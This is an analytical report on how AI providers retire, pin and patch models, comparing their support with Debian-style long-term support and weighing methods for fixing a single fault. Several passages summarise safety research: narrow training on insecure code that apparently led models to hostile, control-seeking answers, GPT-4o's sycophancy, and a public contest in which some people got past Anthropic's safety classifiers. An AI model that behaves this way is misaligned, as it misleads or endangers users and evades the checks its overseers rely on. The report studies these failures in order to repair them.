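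These differences suggest that supporting models for longer is technically feasible and that each seller chooses how long to keep a model running. Retirement dates can also vary by deployment type. Microsoft retired the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot for single-region customers on 31 March 2026, but scheduled its retirement for other customers on 1 October.

Microsoft's and Anthropic's retirement dates for Claude Opus 4.1 contradict each other. Anthropic states that its own dates apply on Microsoft's Foundry, but that Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock and Google sets them for the version of Claude it runs. A customer who relied on Microsoft's schedule in June could have expected to have the model for 75 days longer than Anthropic intended to serve it.

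Google's two services also follow different retirement schedules. On 19 October 2026, eleven days after the Gemini API redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google Cloud made fine-tuning of that model generally available. A month later, Google Cloud still listed both 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported. One developer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why that model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but was due to retire on Google Cloud on 20 October.

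Moving to another cloud can thus give a customer more time, if the customer's rules allow it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer with a family wellness app said its data had to stay in Canada, where Google offered no newer Gemini model. The customer had also received two dates for the end of normal support, 16 and 20 October. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November.

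Snapshot dates also matter to auditors, because Anthropic has said that Claude models with the same date are identical on every platform. Tests of the weights on one platform should therefore apply to the others, but tests of the whole system may not, since each cloud can add its own filters and serving software.

### What each company promises

None of the four companies commits to correcting faults in the behaviour of a model it already serves. Microsoft comes closest by patching security holes in the software that runs the model, but it says these patches do not affect the model's outputs, so they can't correct a harmful answer. Anthropic can tighten a classifier around an existing Claude model, but it releases any correction to the weights under a new model name. Customers have to migrate to get that correction, which makes it equivalent to a Debian upgrade rather than a backported fix.

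The table includes OpenAI and Debian for comparison.

| Provider | Promised life | Minimum or recent notice | Silent changes allowed | Fixes promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a year from launch | 60 days | Not to weights or configuration; filters and serving software can change | None |
| Mistral | No fixed minimum | 6 months; 1 month for previews | Only for experimental and preview models | None |
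| Google, Gemini API | No fixed minimum | 2 weeks for previews; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon and 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stable models "usually don't change", but old names can lead to new models | None |
| Google Cloud | Varies by model | Date announced after the next stable version; closed to new users 1 month before | Aliases move automatically | None |
| Microsoft | 18 months, or about 12 for many newer models | 60 days; 30 for previews | Not to weights after general availability; automatic upgrade at retirement unless the customer opts out | Security patches to the serving software |
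| OpenAI | No fixed minimum | 6 months; 3 for image and specialised models | Snapshots are meant to stay fixed | None |
| Debian stable | About 3 years, then LTS to at least 5 | Approximate end known at release | No; Debian publishes its changes | Security fixes, with some exceptions |

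## GitHub Copilot and NVIDIA: long-term support sold for AI

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, already uses the term "long-term support" (LTS) for a frontier model. Its coding assistant, Copilot, lets developers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On 18 March 2026, GitHub (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as Copilot's first LTS model. It promised to keep the model available for 12 months from launch, so that companies have the stability they need for "internal security and safety reviews".

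Only customers on the Business and Enterprise plans get this promise. For individual subscribers, GitHub can withdraw the model on its ordinary schedule.

### Two ways to count a year

The LTS period runs from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI launched the model, to 4 February 2027. GitHub began adding the model to Copilot on 9 February and announced the LTS promise five weeks later, when 323 days of the period were left.

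GitHub's documentation page *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* counts the year from the day GitHub designates the model. Support would then last until 17 March 2027, 41 days after the February date. GitHub repeated the February date in a second announcement in May, so customers should plan for that one. GitHub could honour either date, because OpenAI will serve the model until 1 April 2027.

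A year is a long time for Copilot to keep a model, but Anthropic and Microsoft normally keep one for about that long or longer. Developers who use GPT-5.3-Codex through OpenAI's API will have it for 401 days without any LTS promise, compared with the 360 days that Copilot guarantees its LTS customers.

The one reason GitHub gave for choosing this model was that its code had a "significantly high code survival rate" among enterprise customers. This presumably means that much of the code was still in customers' projects some time later, but GitHub didn't define the rate or publish a figure. The model had been in Copilot for only 37 days, so the data can't show how its code held up beyond about five weeks. Debian 13, by comparison, spent 21 weeks in its freeze. Code can also survive because nobody has noticed its flaws.

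### The default model

GitHub also made GPT-5.3-Codex the base model for Copilot, replacing GPT-4.1. Developers get the base model if their organisation hasn't approved any other. Customers had 60 days to update the extensions that connect their code editors to Copilot, and on 17 May GitHub switched the model on for all Business and Enterprise organisations (GitHub, *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026).

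It makes sense to give organisations that haven't reviewed anything a model that will stay available for a while. But the switch set a deadline for reviews. A company that began a three-month security review on 18 March would have had the model enabled a month before the review ended.

The LTS promise doesn't cover price. Requests to GPT-4.1 didn't count against a customer's allowance of premium requests, whereas each request to GPT-5.3-Codex used one. GitHub planned to withdraw GPT-4.1 on 1 June, when it switched Copilot to usage-based billing.

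GitHub has since made it easier for new models to reach companies. Administrators used to have to switch on each one. In *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), GitHub announced that from 26 August, generally available models would be on unless an administrator turned off a single global setting. If an administrator has already allowed or blocked a particular model, that choice stands. GitHub doesn't automatically switch on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or models that its data retention agreement doesn't cover.

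A company can therefore choose between something like two release channels. By default, its developers get new models as they arrive. If it turns the setting off and stays with GPT-5.3-Codex, it has a slow channel with only that model in it.

### How quickly Copilot's other models leave

*Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects dates for German developers. Those dates and GitHub's notices show how much the LTS label adds.

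| Model | Added to Copilot | Removal date | Days in Copilot | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 14 January 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 142 | About a month |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 228 | 31 days |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 July 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 93 | About a month |
| Kimi K3 | 6 August 2026 | 14 December 2026 | 130 | 31 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 14 December 2026 | 62 | 31 days |
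| GPT-5.3-Codex (LTS) | 9 February 2026 | 4 February 2027 at the earliest | 360 | 323 days |

GPT-5.2-Codex, the direct predecessor of the LTS model, became generally available on GitHub on 14 January. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* set its removal for 1 June, and GitHub removed it four days late, according to its *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026). A company that spent the first 60 days after release reviewing GPT-5.2-Codex would have had 82 days left to use it. The same review of Gemini 4 Argon would leave two days. A company that started the same review of GPT-5.3-Codex on the day GitHub announced the LTS promise would have about 260 days left.

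GitHub has kept its promise so far. On 19 October, it removed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but left the older GPT-5.3-Codex in place. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026) lists ten more removals between 16 November and 18 December, and GPT-5.3-Codex isn't among them.

In several cases, GitHub removed a model that its developer still served. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5 as active until at least 9 June 2027, but Copilot drops it on 14 December 2026. Cornelißen points out that a team using both Copilot and Anthropic's API will no longer have the same models in both places, which matters most if the team has tuned its prompts or tests to one model. GitHub had less choice with Gemini 4 Argon, because Google will start redirecting requests for it to another model a day after Copilot drops it. A reseller can offer LTS only if the developer keeps serving the model, which is probably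 why GitHub describes the arrangement as a partnership with OpenAI.

The companies that review models most carefully have the most work to do when a model is retired. GitHub enables the suggested replacement automatically unless an administrator has turned off the global setting. KBY Technologies calls this a "quiet trap" because the setting that blocks new models also blocks replacements for old ones. An LTS model spares such a company most of this work until the LTS period ends.

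GitHub doesn't appear to have named a second LTS model by early December 2026. To give customers the usual 60 days with a new base model before 4 February, it would have to announce one by 6 December. It could also keep GPT-5.3-Codex a little longer, until OpenAI shuts it down. Debian's users normally have about a year in which the old and new stable releases both get regular support, so they can test the new one while the old one is still safe to use. GitHub's customers don't know whether they will have any such overlap.

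### GitHub's offer against the four promises

GitHub clearly makes one of the four promises that "stable" can imply, which is that the model will remain available. It also gave ten months' notice of the earliest date it could withdraw the model. When GitHub made the offer, OpenAI had not announced a retirement date and guaranteed only three months' notice for Codex models, so Copilot's customers gained some certainty they didn't have under OpenAI's policy.

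GitHub promises nothing about the model's behaviour. Its *Learning about new features and models* describes LTS as a way for companies to "build workflows around a stable model", but GitHub doesn't say that the weights, the system prompt or the tools will stay the same for the year. OpenAI lists the model under the undated name `gpt-5.3-codex`, so a change to the weights wouldn't show in the name.

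Copilot also runs a few "utility models" that power background features. Companies can't disable them, and GitHub advises administrators to monitor them for compliance with company rules. A reviewer who approved GPT-5.3-Codex in April has therefore approved only one of the product's several models, and GitHub can replace the others without breaking its LTS promise.

GitHub removed Claude Opus 5 from Copilot's model menu on 16 November but kept it for what it calls "runtime refusal fallback". KBY Technologies takes this to mean that Copilot may pass a request to Opus 5 if the developer's chosen model declines it. GitHub hasn't said how long it will keep Opus 5 as a fallback.

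The LTS announcements and documentation don't mention fixes. Suppose a security team finds in August that GPT-5.3-Codex often writes password checks that an attacker can bypass. A Debian user who reported an equivalent fault could reasonably expect a backport, but GitHub has made no commitment to act on a Copilot customer's report before February. The customer could add an instruction to its prompts, check the code with another tool, or move to a newer model and start the review again.

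A coding model can also become less safe without changing, because its knowledge goes out of date. GPT-5.3-Codex finished training before PHP's developers repaired the PHP2Shell flaws in October 2026. Unless Copilot looks up current information, the model may recommend a version of PHP that is no longer safe. Debian updates the time-zone data in its stable release for a similar reason. An LTS model would need updates on important changes like this, most likely through its tools and the documents it is given.

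GitHub's LTS gives reviewers time, which was the company's stated purpose. It is closer to guaranteed access to a model for a year than to what Debian or Red Hat mean by support.

### NVIDIA maintains the software around the model

NVIDIA, whose chips run most large AI models, sells support that includes repairs, but for a different layer, the programs for building and serving models in its AI Enterprise package. NVIDIA's *Application Layer Software* describes three release channels, which the company calls branches.

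| Branch | New version | Support | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Every month | 1 month | In the next monthly version |
| Production | Every 6 months | 9 months | Monthly |
| Long-term support | Every 30 months | 3 years | Quarterly |

The long-term branch is for heavily regulated industries, where a company may need to keep running an application for years after certifying it. NVIDIA fixes bugs in the branch and patches security vulnerabilities that it rates high or critical. Each new long-term version is due six months before support for the previous one ends, which should give customers time to move. NVIDIA reserves the right to change these schedules.

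The current long-term version came out in November 2024, and its support ends in October 2027. It contains four products:

- PyTorch, a toolkit for training and running neural networks
- TensorRT, which makes a trained model run faster on NVIDIA's chips
- Triton Inference Server, which receives requests and passes them to a model
- RAPIDS, which processes large tables of data.

The list includes no models. NVIDIA packages several models with published weights, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and versions of Meta's Llama, but puts them in the production branch, which has nine months of support. For that branch, it promises security updates for software vulnerabilities but doesn't mention faults in a model's answers.

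If the imaginary insurer ran its claims model on Triton, a flaw in Triton might let an outsider crash the server or read other customers' claims. NVIDIA would fix the flaw, and the insurer could install the fix without changing the model. But if the model flagged too many honest customers for investigation, NVIDIA's updates wouldn't help.

The long-term branch also has the usual LTS problem of slower fixes. It gets scheduled fixes quarterly, while the production branch gets them monthly. A customer on the long-term branch could therefore wait up to about three months for a fix, and attackers have exploited other flaws within days. NVIDIA may well publish urgent fixes sooner, but its schedule doesn't guarantee that.

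The products in the branch are older than its release date suggests. NVIDIA numbers most of them by year and month, and versions such as 23.08 point to August 2023. Those versions were about 15 months old when the three years of support began. A model published in 2026 may use designs that this software can't run, so a customer who wants three years of fixes may have to choose an older model.

NVIDIA listed this version as compatible with one set of drivers and management software. That set reached end of life in July 2026, and NVIDIA now tells customers to check that the long-term branch works on a newer one. A customer who bought three years of stability for the middle layer therefore has to replace the drivers and management software beneath it after less than two years. GitHub's customers have a similar problem with utility models.

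### Keeping a copy of the weights

Users can avoid retirement dates by downloading a model's weights and running them on their own computers. This is the strongest form of pinning, because nobody else can alter or withdraw the copy. It will still work if the developer closes down or abandons the model, as long as the user has suitable machines and software.

An open-weight model that someone else serves gives a team much less control. Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the first open-weight model in Copilot's menu on 1 July 2026, when GitHub began hosting it on Microsoft's computers. GitHub set its removal for 2 October and suggested Kimi K3 instead, then scheduled K3's removal for 73 days after that date. GitHub keeps open-weight models off by default, so companies had to switch K3 on themselves. In mid-November, Cornelißen reported that GitHub had yet to name a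 successor to K3. A team can look for another host or serve the model itself, if the licence allows it, but it can't make GitHub keep the model.

At least one customer has asked a model host to commit to long-term support. In *Offer separate short-term and long-term support LLM endpoints*, Schaller suggested that Nebius, a cloud company that serves open-weight models, label each model as short-term or long-term. Nebius could replace a short-term model without further notice as soon as a better version came out. A long-term model would stay available until an end date set at the start, "even if the model is somewhat outdated". Schaller argued that this would also help Nebius by keeping the number of models it serves manageable. Nebius marked the request "In Review".

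One request is weak evidence of demand, but the proposed exchange is sensible. Users who want the newest model would give up advance notice they may not need, which would free capacity for users who need a fixed date. Schaller, like GitHub, asked for reliable availability and didn't mention repairs.

A company that keeps its own copy has to arrange repairs itself. It can patch the serving software with updates from NVIDIA or open-source projects, add filters, and change the system prompt. To fix a fault in the weights, it can train the model further, which may change other answers, or switch to a later version if the developer publishes one. The developer usually hasn't promised to correct the old version. Another company could legally offer such repairs for many models, much as Freexian does for old Debian releases.

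The developer also can't make anyone install a correction. If Moonshot discovered that a certain phrase made Kimi K3 ignore its instructions, it could publish new weights and a warning, but it wouldn't have a list of everyone with a copy. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from all its ChatGPT users in about a day.

Removing a downloaded model can be difficult even for a company that wants to. Suppose that after two years of use, the insurer decides that one is unsafe. Its claims system runs the original weights, the fraud team has a version trained on past cases, and a supplier has built the same model into the program that drafts letters to customers. The insurer has to find all three, choose and test replacements, and repeat the fraud team's training. A retirement date would have forced the company to practise at least part of this work earlier. With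 its own copy, it can put the work off for as long as the model seems to be working, and the people who set it up may have left by the time it has to be replaced.

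## Correcting one fault in a model without changing the rest

A company that keeps one model in service for years will eventually find a fault that it must fix before the next model is released. Software maintainers would backport a fix, and a reviewer would read the few changed lines. With a model, someone has to change the weights or the system around them, and then find out what else changed in the model's behavior.

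Suppose hospital staff ask a pinned model about medicines. For one drug, the maximum dose is 40 milligrams a day, or 20 for patients with kidney disease, but the model gives 40 for everyone. A good patch would correct the answer for patients with kidney disease, however staff word the question, without changing the answer for other patients or the answers about other drugs.

### Why nobody can review a change to weights

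A reviewer who reads the six-line fix to Debian's photo organiser can see that it only checks for a missing date. A model has no comparable lines to edit for its answers about kidney disease, because each answer depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights also contributes to answers on many other subjects.

Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that researchers often use for repair experiments, has eight billion weights. One common editing method changes a large matrix in each of five layers, about 290 million weights in total. An auditor could list every change exactly, but nobody can tell from entries such as "0.01312 became 0.01309" which answers will differ. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but not reliably enough to skip testing, so in practice the auditor has to ask the model questions.

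### Editing the weights directly

Model editing means calculating a change to a few matrices that should alter one answer and preserve the others. Many methods treat certain matrices as a store of facts. An internal description of the subject goes in, such as this drug and kidney disease, and the associated fact comes out. Researchers first find the layers where intervening has the most effect on the answer. They then choose the change Δ to a matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

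Σ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ is the model's internal description of a question to correct, and mᵢ is the output that would lead to the right answer. The first part is small when the corrections work. The kⱼ are descriptions of a sample of other material, often from Wikipedia, and the second part is small when the change barely affects them. The number λ sets the weight of preservation relative to correction. The formula protects other knowledge only to the extent that the sample represents it, and a sample from Wikipedia may well contain nothing about the 40-milligram limit for patients with healthy kidneys.

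Published success rates are often above 95%, but they depend on a lenient test. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains that researchers commonly count an edit as successful if the model rates the new fact as more likely than the old one. The hospital's model could pass by rating 20 milligrams as slightly more likely than 40, and still answer 30. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models on ordinary questions and found an average success rate of 38.5%. The rate fell much further when edits were made one after another, as patches to a long-lived model would be.

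The usual tests for side effects are also too lenient. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits at once to Llama 3 8B and then asked it about other facts. Its score against a list of correct answers rose from 21.3% to 23.4%, which suggested that the edits had done no harm. But the edited model's most likely next token (a word or part of one) matched the original model's for only 77% of the questions, and for fewer than half of a second set.

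The hospital needs one edit, not 2,000, and an answer can start with a different word and still mean the same thing. Still, none of the ten methods that Liu and colleagues compared corrected the model reliably while changing little else. The method that changed the least kept 98% of the next tokens on the first set, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

A study of outdated programming advice is closer to the hospital's problem. Software libraries sometimes replace one function with another, and models trained on old code keep recommending the old one. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten editing methods on three small coding models, using more than 3,000 cases in which a model had suggested an outdated function. They checked whether the edited model gave the new function for the original code, for a reworded version, and for different code with the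 same fault. They also checked whether the model chose the same functions as before in similar code that involved neither the old function nor the new one.

The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder, in percent.

| Method | Original code corrected | Reworded code corrected | Different code corrected | Unrelated choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
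| MEMIT (uses a formula like the one above) | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| GRACE (stores corrections in an added memory) | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| AdaLoRA (trains small add-ons to the weights) | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L (the same, in selected layers) | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| REPLACEAPI (corrects the output, not the weights) | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

GRACE changed almost nothing else in the model, but it mostly learned the exact prompts it was given. At the hospital, it might correct the answer to "What is the maximum dose in kidney disease?" but not the answer to the same question about a patient whose blood test shows failing kidneys. AdaLoRA learned the correction more generally but changed about half of the unrelated choices.

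AdaLoRA-L, the researchers' own improvement, leaves alone the layers that matter for every function and edits only those that matter mainly for the one in question. Even so, it changed roughly one in nine of the choices that the original model made consistently. The model's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell only from 46.9% to 46.3%, so a provider that ran only that test would have concluded that the edit had no side effects. Lin and colleagues tested for side effects on unrelated code chosen to resemble the edited cases, so random code would probably have changed less.

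### A short round of further training

The provider could instead write correct answers about the drug and train the model on them. Training makes those answers more likely but does not by itself prevent other answers from changing, so the provider has to mix in examples of the behaviour it wants to keep.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the best-known warning about narrow training in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When they trained the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%.

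The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in each training example asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The effect was stronger when test questions were formatted like the training examples.

Their training data was deliberately bad, while a patch would contain correct answers. The experiment shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread, but not that a repair would do this kind of damage. The risk is greater if the patch itself contains mistakes, since other researchers have produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. But a few wrong doses among many right ones probably wouldn't be enough to cause misalignment, since in another experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, at least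 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure.

Later studies partly explain when the spread happens:

- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern of internal activity that the model already had before the narrow training. Blocking this pattern during training cut the misaligned answers from 27.7% to none. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the problem, so a provider whose patch goes wrong should restore the old weights and not try to patch the patch.
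- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the spread is uneven, and that the original model's internal activity could predict which questions would go wrong. That might eventually tell a provider what to retest first.
- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the damage depends on the data. Insecure code led to control-seeking and violations of privacy, while incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

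Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an argument that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task. If the same is true of good behaviour, narrow patches will be hard to make by training alone.

OpenAI's models picked up a harmless habit in a similar way. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward signal that happened to favour answers mentioning goblins and gremlins. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers given in that personality, yet during training, mentions of these creatures rose almost as fast in answers without it.

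Two projects have tested training as a way to correct a fault. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an AI agent that starts from a single bad answer, writes similar requests that should trigger the fault and harmless ones that resemble them, and trains the model on both, mixed with ordinary material. They decided beforehand that the fault should appear in under 5% of test cases and that scores on general tests should fall by no more than 1%. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate of sycophantic answers on an outside test fell from 68% to 42%, while a general-knowledge score stayed at about 52%.

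The method did not transfer well to Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers used the Qwen settings with a simple random mix of examples, the model's general-knowledge score fell from 46% to 12%. The agent could prevent this only by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary material, and the fault's rate then fell by little more than two percentage points. The researchers advise developers to include such examples in a model's general training instead of training a finished model further. That would fix the fault in the next release but would not help a customer who has pinned the old one.

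In the other, larger project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to repair ten kinds of fault in small open-weight models, with about half an hour of training for each attempt. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen. But the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Every repair passed the project's check for side effects, because with only 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could rule out only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. Hospital staff might notice the loss when the model stopped giving doses in the units they had asked for.

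Repairing one fault can also worsen another. When Chen and colleagues moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they worked on all ten faults together and rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse.

### Changing the system prompt

The hospital could add a line to its system prompt stating that the limit is 20 milligrams for patients with kidney disease. This patch leaves the weights unchanged, anyone can read it, and deleting the line restores the old prompt. If the hospital uses an API, it normally writes the prompt itself, so the provider would have to either ask every customer to add the line or insert its own text.

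OpenAI used this method to suppress the goblins. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, and removed the faulty reward from later training. It also published a command that let users delete the instruction and restore the goblins.

A readable line in a prompt can still have effects that nobody foresees. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited most final answers to 100 words and remarks between steps to 25. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regressions, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained about quality, the company tested its prompt line by line with a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. It now runs a broad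 set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout, much like Debian's route from unstable to testing.

The hospital's new prompt line might also make the model start giving 20 milligrams as the dose for everyone, or bring up kidney disease in questions about other drugs. A prompt is also a weak remedy for a general tendency. In the A3 experiments on sycophancy, a prompt with 20 worked examples left a failure rate of 35% on unfamiliar cases, compared with 5.3% after training.

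### Filtering requests and answers

Anthropic's classifiers are the most thoroughly measured safety filters. They are models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed, has Claude generate many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and trains the classifiers on them.

| | First version (2025) | Newer version (2026) |
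|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its attack figures for the first version of the classifiers on 10,000 artificial attacks. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance. In a public contest, 339 people tried to get past the classifiers, and four succeeded on all eight test questions, one of them using the same method for every question. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, but in normal use it could have updated them as attacks appeared, without changing the model.

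The newer version uses less compute because it works in two stages. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a check that takes very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newer version uses 3.5% of the compute of the earlier classifiers, which is consistent with the figure of about 1% relative to the model. The two versions were attacked in different kinds of test, so the results don't show how much protection improved.

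If the hospital's provider handled a million harmless requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 unnecessary refusals a day. The low-compute check may also need separate work for each old model, because it depends on that model's internal activity. The classifiers are themselves models, so nobody can review their weights either.

Anthropic's filters can block an answer but not correct it. For the dosing fault, it might work better to add a warning about kidney disease to any answer that names the drug and a dose above 20 milligrams. This rule would be a few readable lines of code, like a backport. It would miss an answer that recommended "two tablets", and it would add the warning to many answers that were already right.

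REPLACEAPI, in the last row of the programming table, is a more elaborate filter. It replaces an outdated function in the model's output with the new one, then has the model continue from there. It changed almost nothing else and performed best on unfamiliar code. But it took about twice as long as the edited model, and users had to wait for the whole completion before seeing any of it. It also got the complete line right in only 23% of the original cases, against 64% for AdaLoRA-L, because the model still filled in the details from what it had learned about the old function. Similarly, a filter that changed "40" to "20" could leave the rest of the answer explaining why 40 is safe.

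### Choosing a patch for the hospital

| Method | What changes | What to retest | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing weights | Many numbers in a few layers | The drug in many wordings, similar drugs, and a broad sample of other questions | Answers before and after; the list of changed weights would mean little |
| Further training | Potentially any behaviour | All of that, plus safety and instruction-following | The training examples, and answers before and after |
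| System prompt | One line of text | Other questions sent with the same prompt | The line itself, and answers with and without it |
| Filter | What reaches the user | Missed errors, false alarms and delay | The rule, or test results if the filter is a classifier |

For a fault this specific, the hospital should probably start with a filter or a prompt line, because anyone can read either one and undo it. The closest equivalent to a software backport therefore leaves the model's weights unchanged. Neither method suits a fault that affects all of a model's answers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, because nobody can write a short rule that captures it. To fix such a fault, the provider would have to retrain the model, and should publish the result as a new snapshot that customers can test before they switch.

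### Testing whether a patch is narrow

A provider can't prove that a patch changed nothing else, but it can measure how much else changed. To do so, it needs several fixed sets of prompts, chosen before anyone writes the patch. It could borrow the design of *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to stop models reciting text from their training data, which tests cases where the edited output is still the right one, then random text, then general benchmarks. For the hospital, the first group would include patients who should still get 40 milligrams and other drugs whose limit is 40.

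The provider should then compare the old and patched models one question at a time. Even if each answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the patched model may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 50 new ones. A hospital that had checked the old model's answers would care about the new errors, no matter how many old ones were fixed.

Some answers will differ between runs even without a patch. With random word selection turned off, DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models in the programming study, repeated its earlier choice of function only 86% of the time. After the AdaLoRA-L edit, the figure was 80%, so the edit accounts for only about 6 of the 20 points of difference. A provider should first measure this baseline by comparing the old model's answers across repeated runs.

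It should also set limits in advance, as the A3 researchers did. For the hospital, the limits might be that at least 99% of kidney questions get the right dose, that no dose changes for other patients in the test, and that fewer than 1% of other answers change in meaning beyond the baseline. A pharmacist would need to read the changed answers, because software can easily find differences but can't always identify which ones matter.

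Small effects can accumulate across patches. If each of 100 patches independently changed 0.1% of answers, nearly 10% would have changed by the end, even though every patch passed its test. Each test should therefore include a comparison with the original release. An auditor who wants to repeat the comparison with private questions needs access to both versions, so the provider has to keep serving the original for a while.

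### How many unchanged answers are enough

Suppose the provider asks the patched model 3,000 questions and finds no regression. If the true regression rate is p, the chance of finding none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 3,000 questions, the limit is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

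| Questions | Regressions found | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

If staff ask the model 1,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.1% would still allow one new error a day. Showing that the rate is below one error in ten days would take about 30,000 questions without a regression.

The calculation assumes the questions are an independent random sample of those the model will receive, and that the provider recognises every regression. Thirty questions in a hundred wordings each don't count as 3,000 independent questions. If reviewers catch only 80% of regressions, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. The limit also doesn't cover requests from attackers, who don't choose them at random.

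Trying several patches weakens the result further. Suppose a provider makes 20 patches, each with a true regression rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of showing no regressions on the 3,000 questions, so if the patches fail on different questions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their scores because they reported the best of roughly 150 methods. The provider should reserve a fresh set of questions to test the patch it finally chooses.

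Rare but serious cases need their own samples. If one question in 2,000 concerns a child's dose, a random sample of 3,000 questions has about a 22% chance of including none of them. The patched model could then get every child's dose wrong and still pass.

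## What forced migrations did to applications and research

When a provider retires a model, its customers have to switch by a fixed date to a replacement that may answer any question differently, whereas a patch is meant to change one behaviour. Until 2026, most of the evidence on how customers coped came from individual companies.

### How open-source projects reacted

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) in which developers replaced a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, keeping only those whose message named the retired model and described moving away from it. Of these, 3,933 concerned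 models that had already shut down, so Kim could tell whether the developers had moved before the shutdown.

Two researchers then checked 300 of the matched commits by hand and judged only 62% to be real migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of available models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after, and Kim adjusted the results for this. By the adjusted estimate, developers made 82% of migrations after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days late.

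The two researchers classed 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a broken application, 45% as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Clear repairs would therefore make up about a third of all migrations.

Popular projects were late about as often as obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help much either. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although in later retirements the fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

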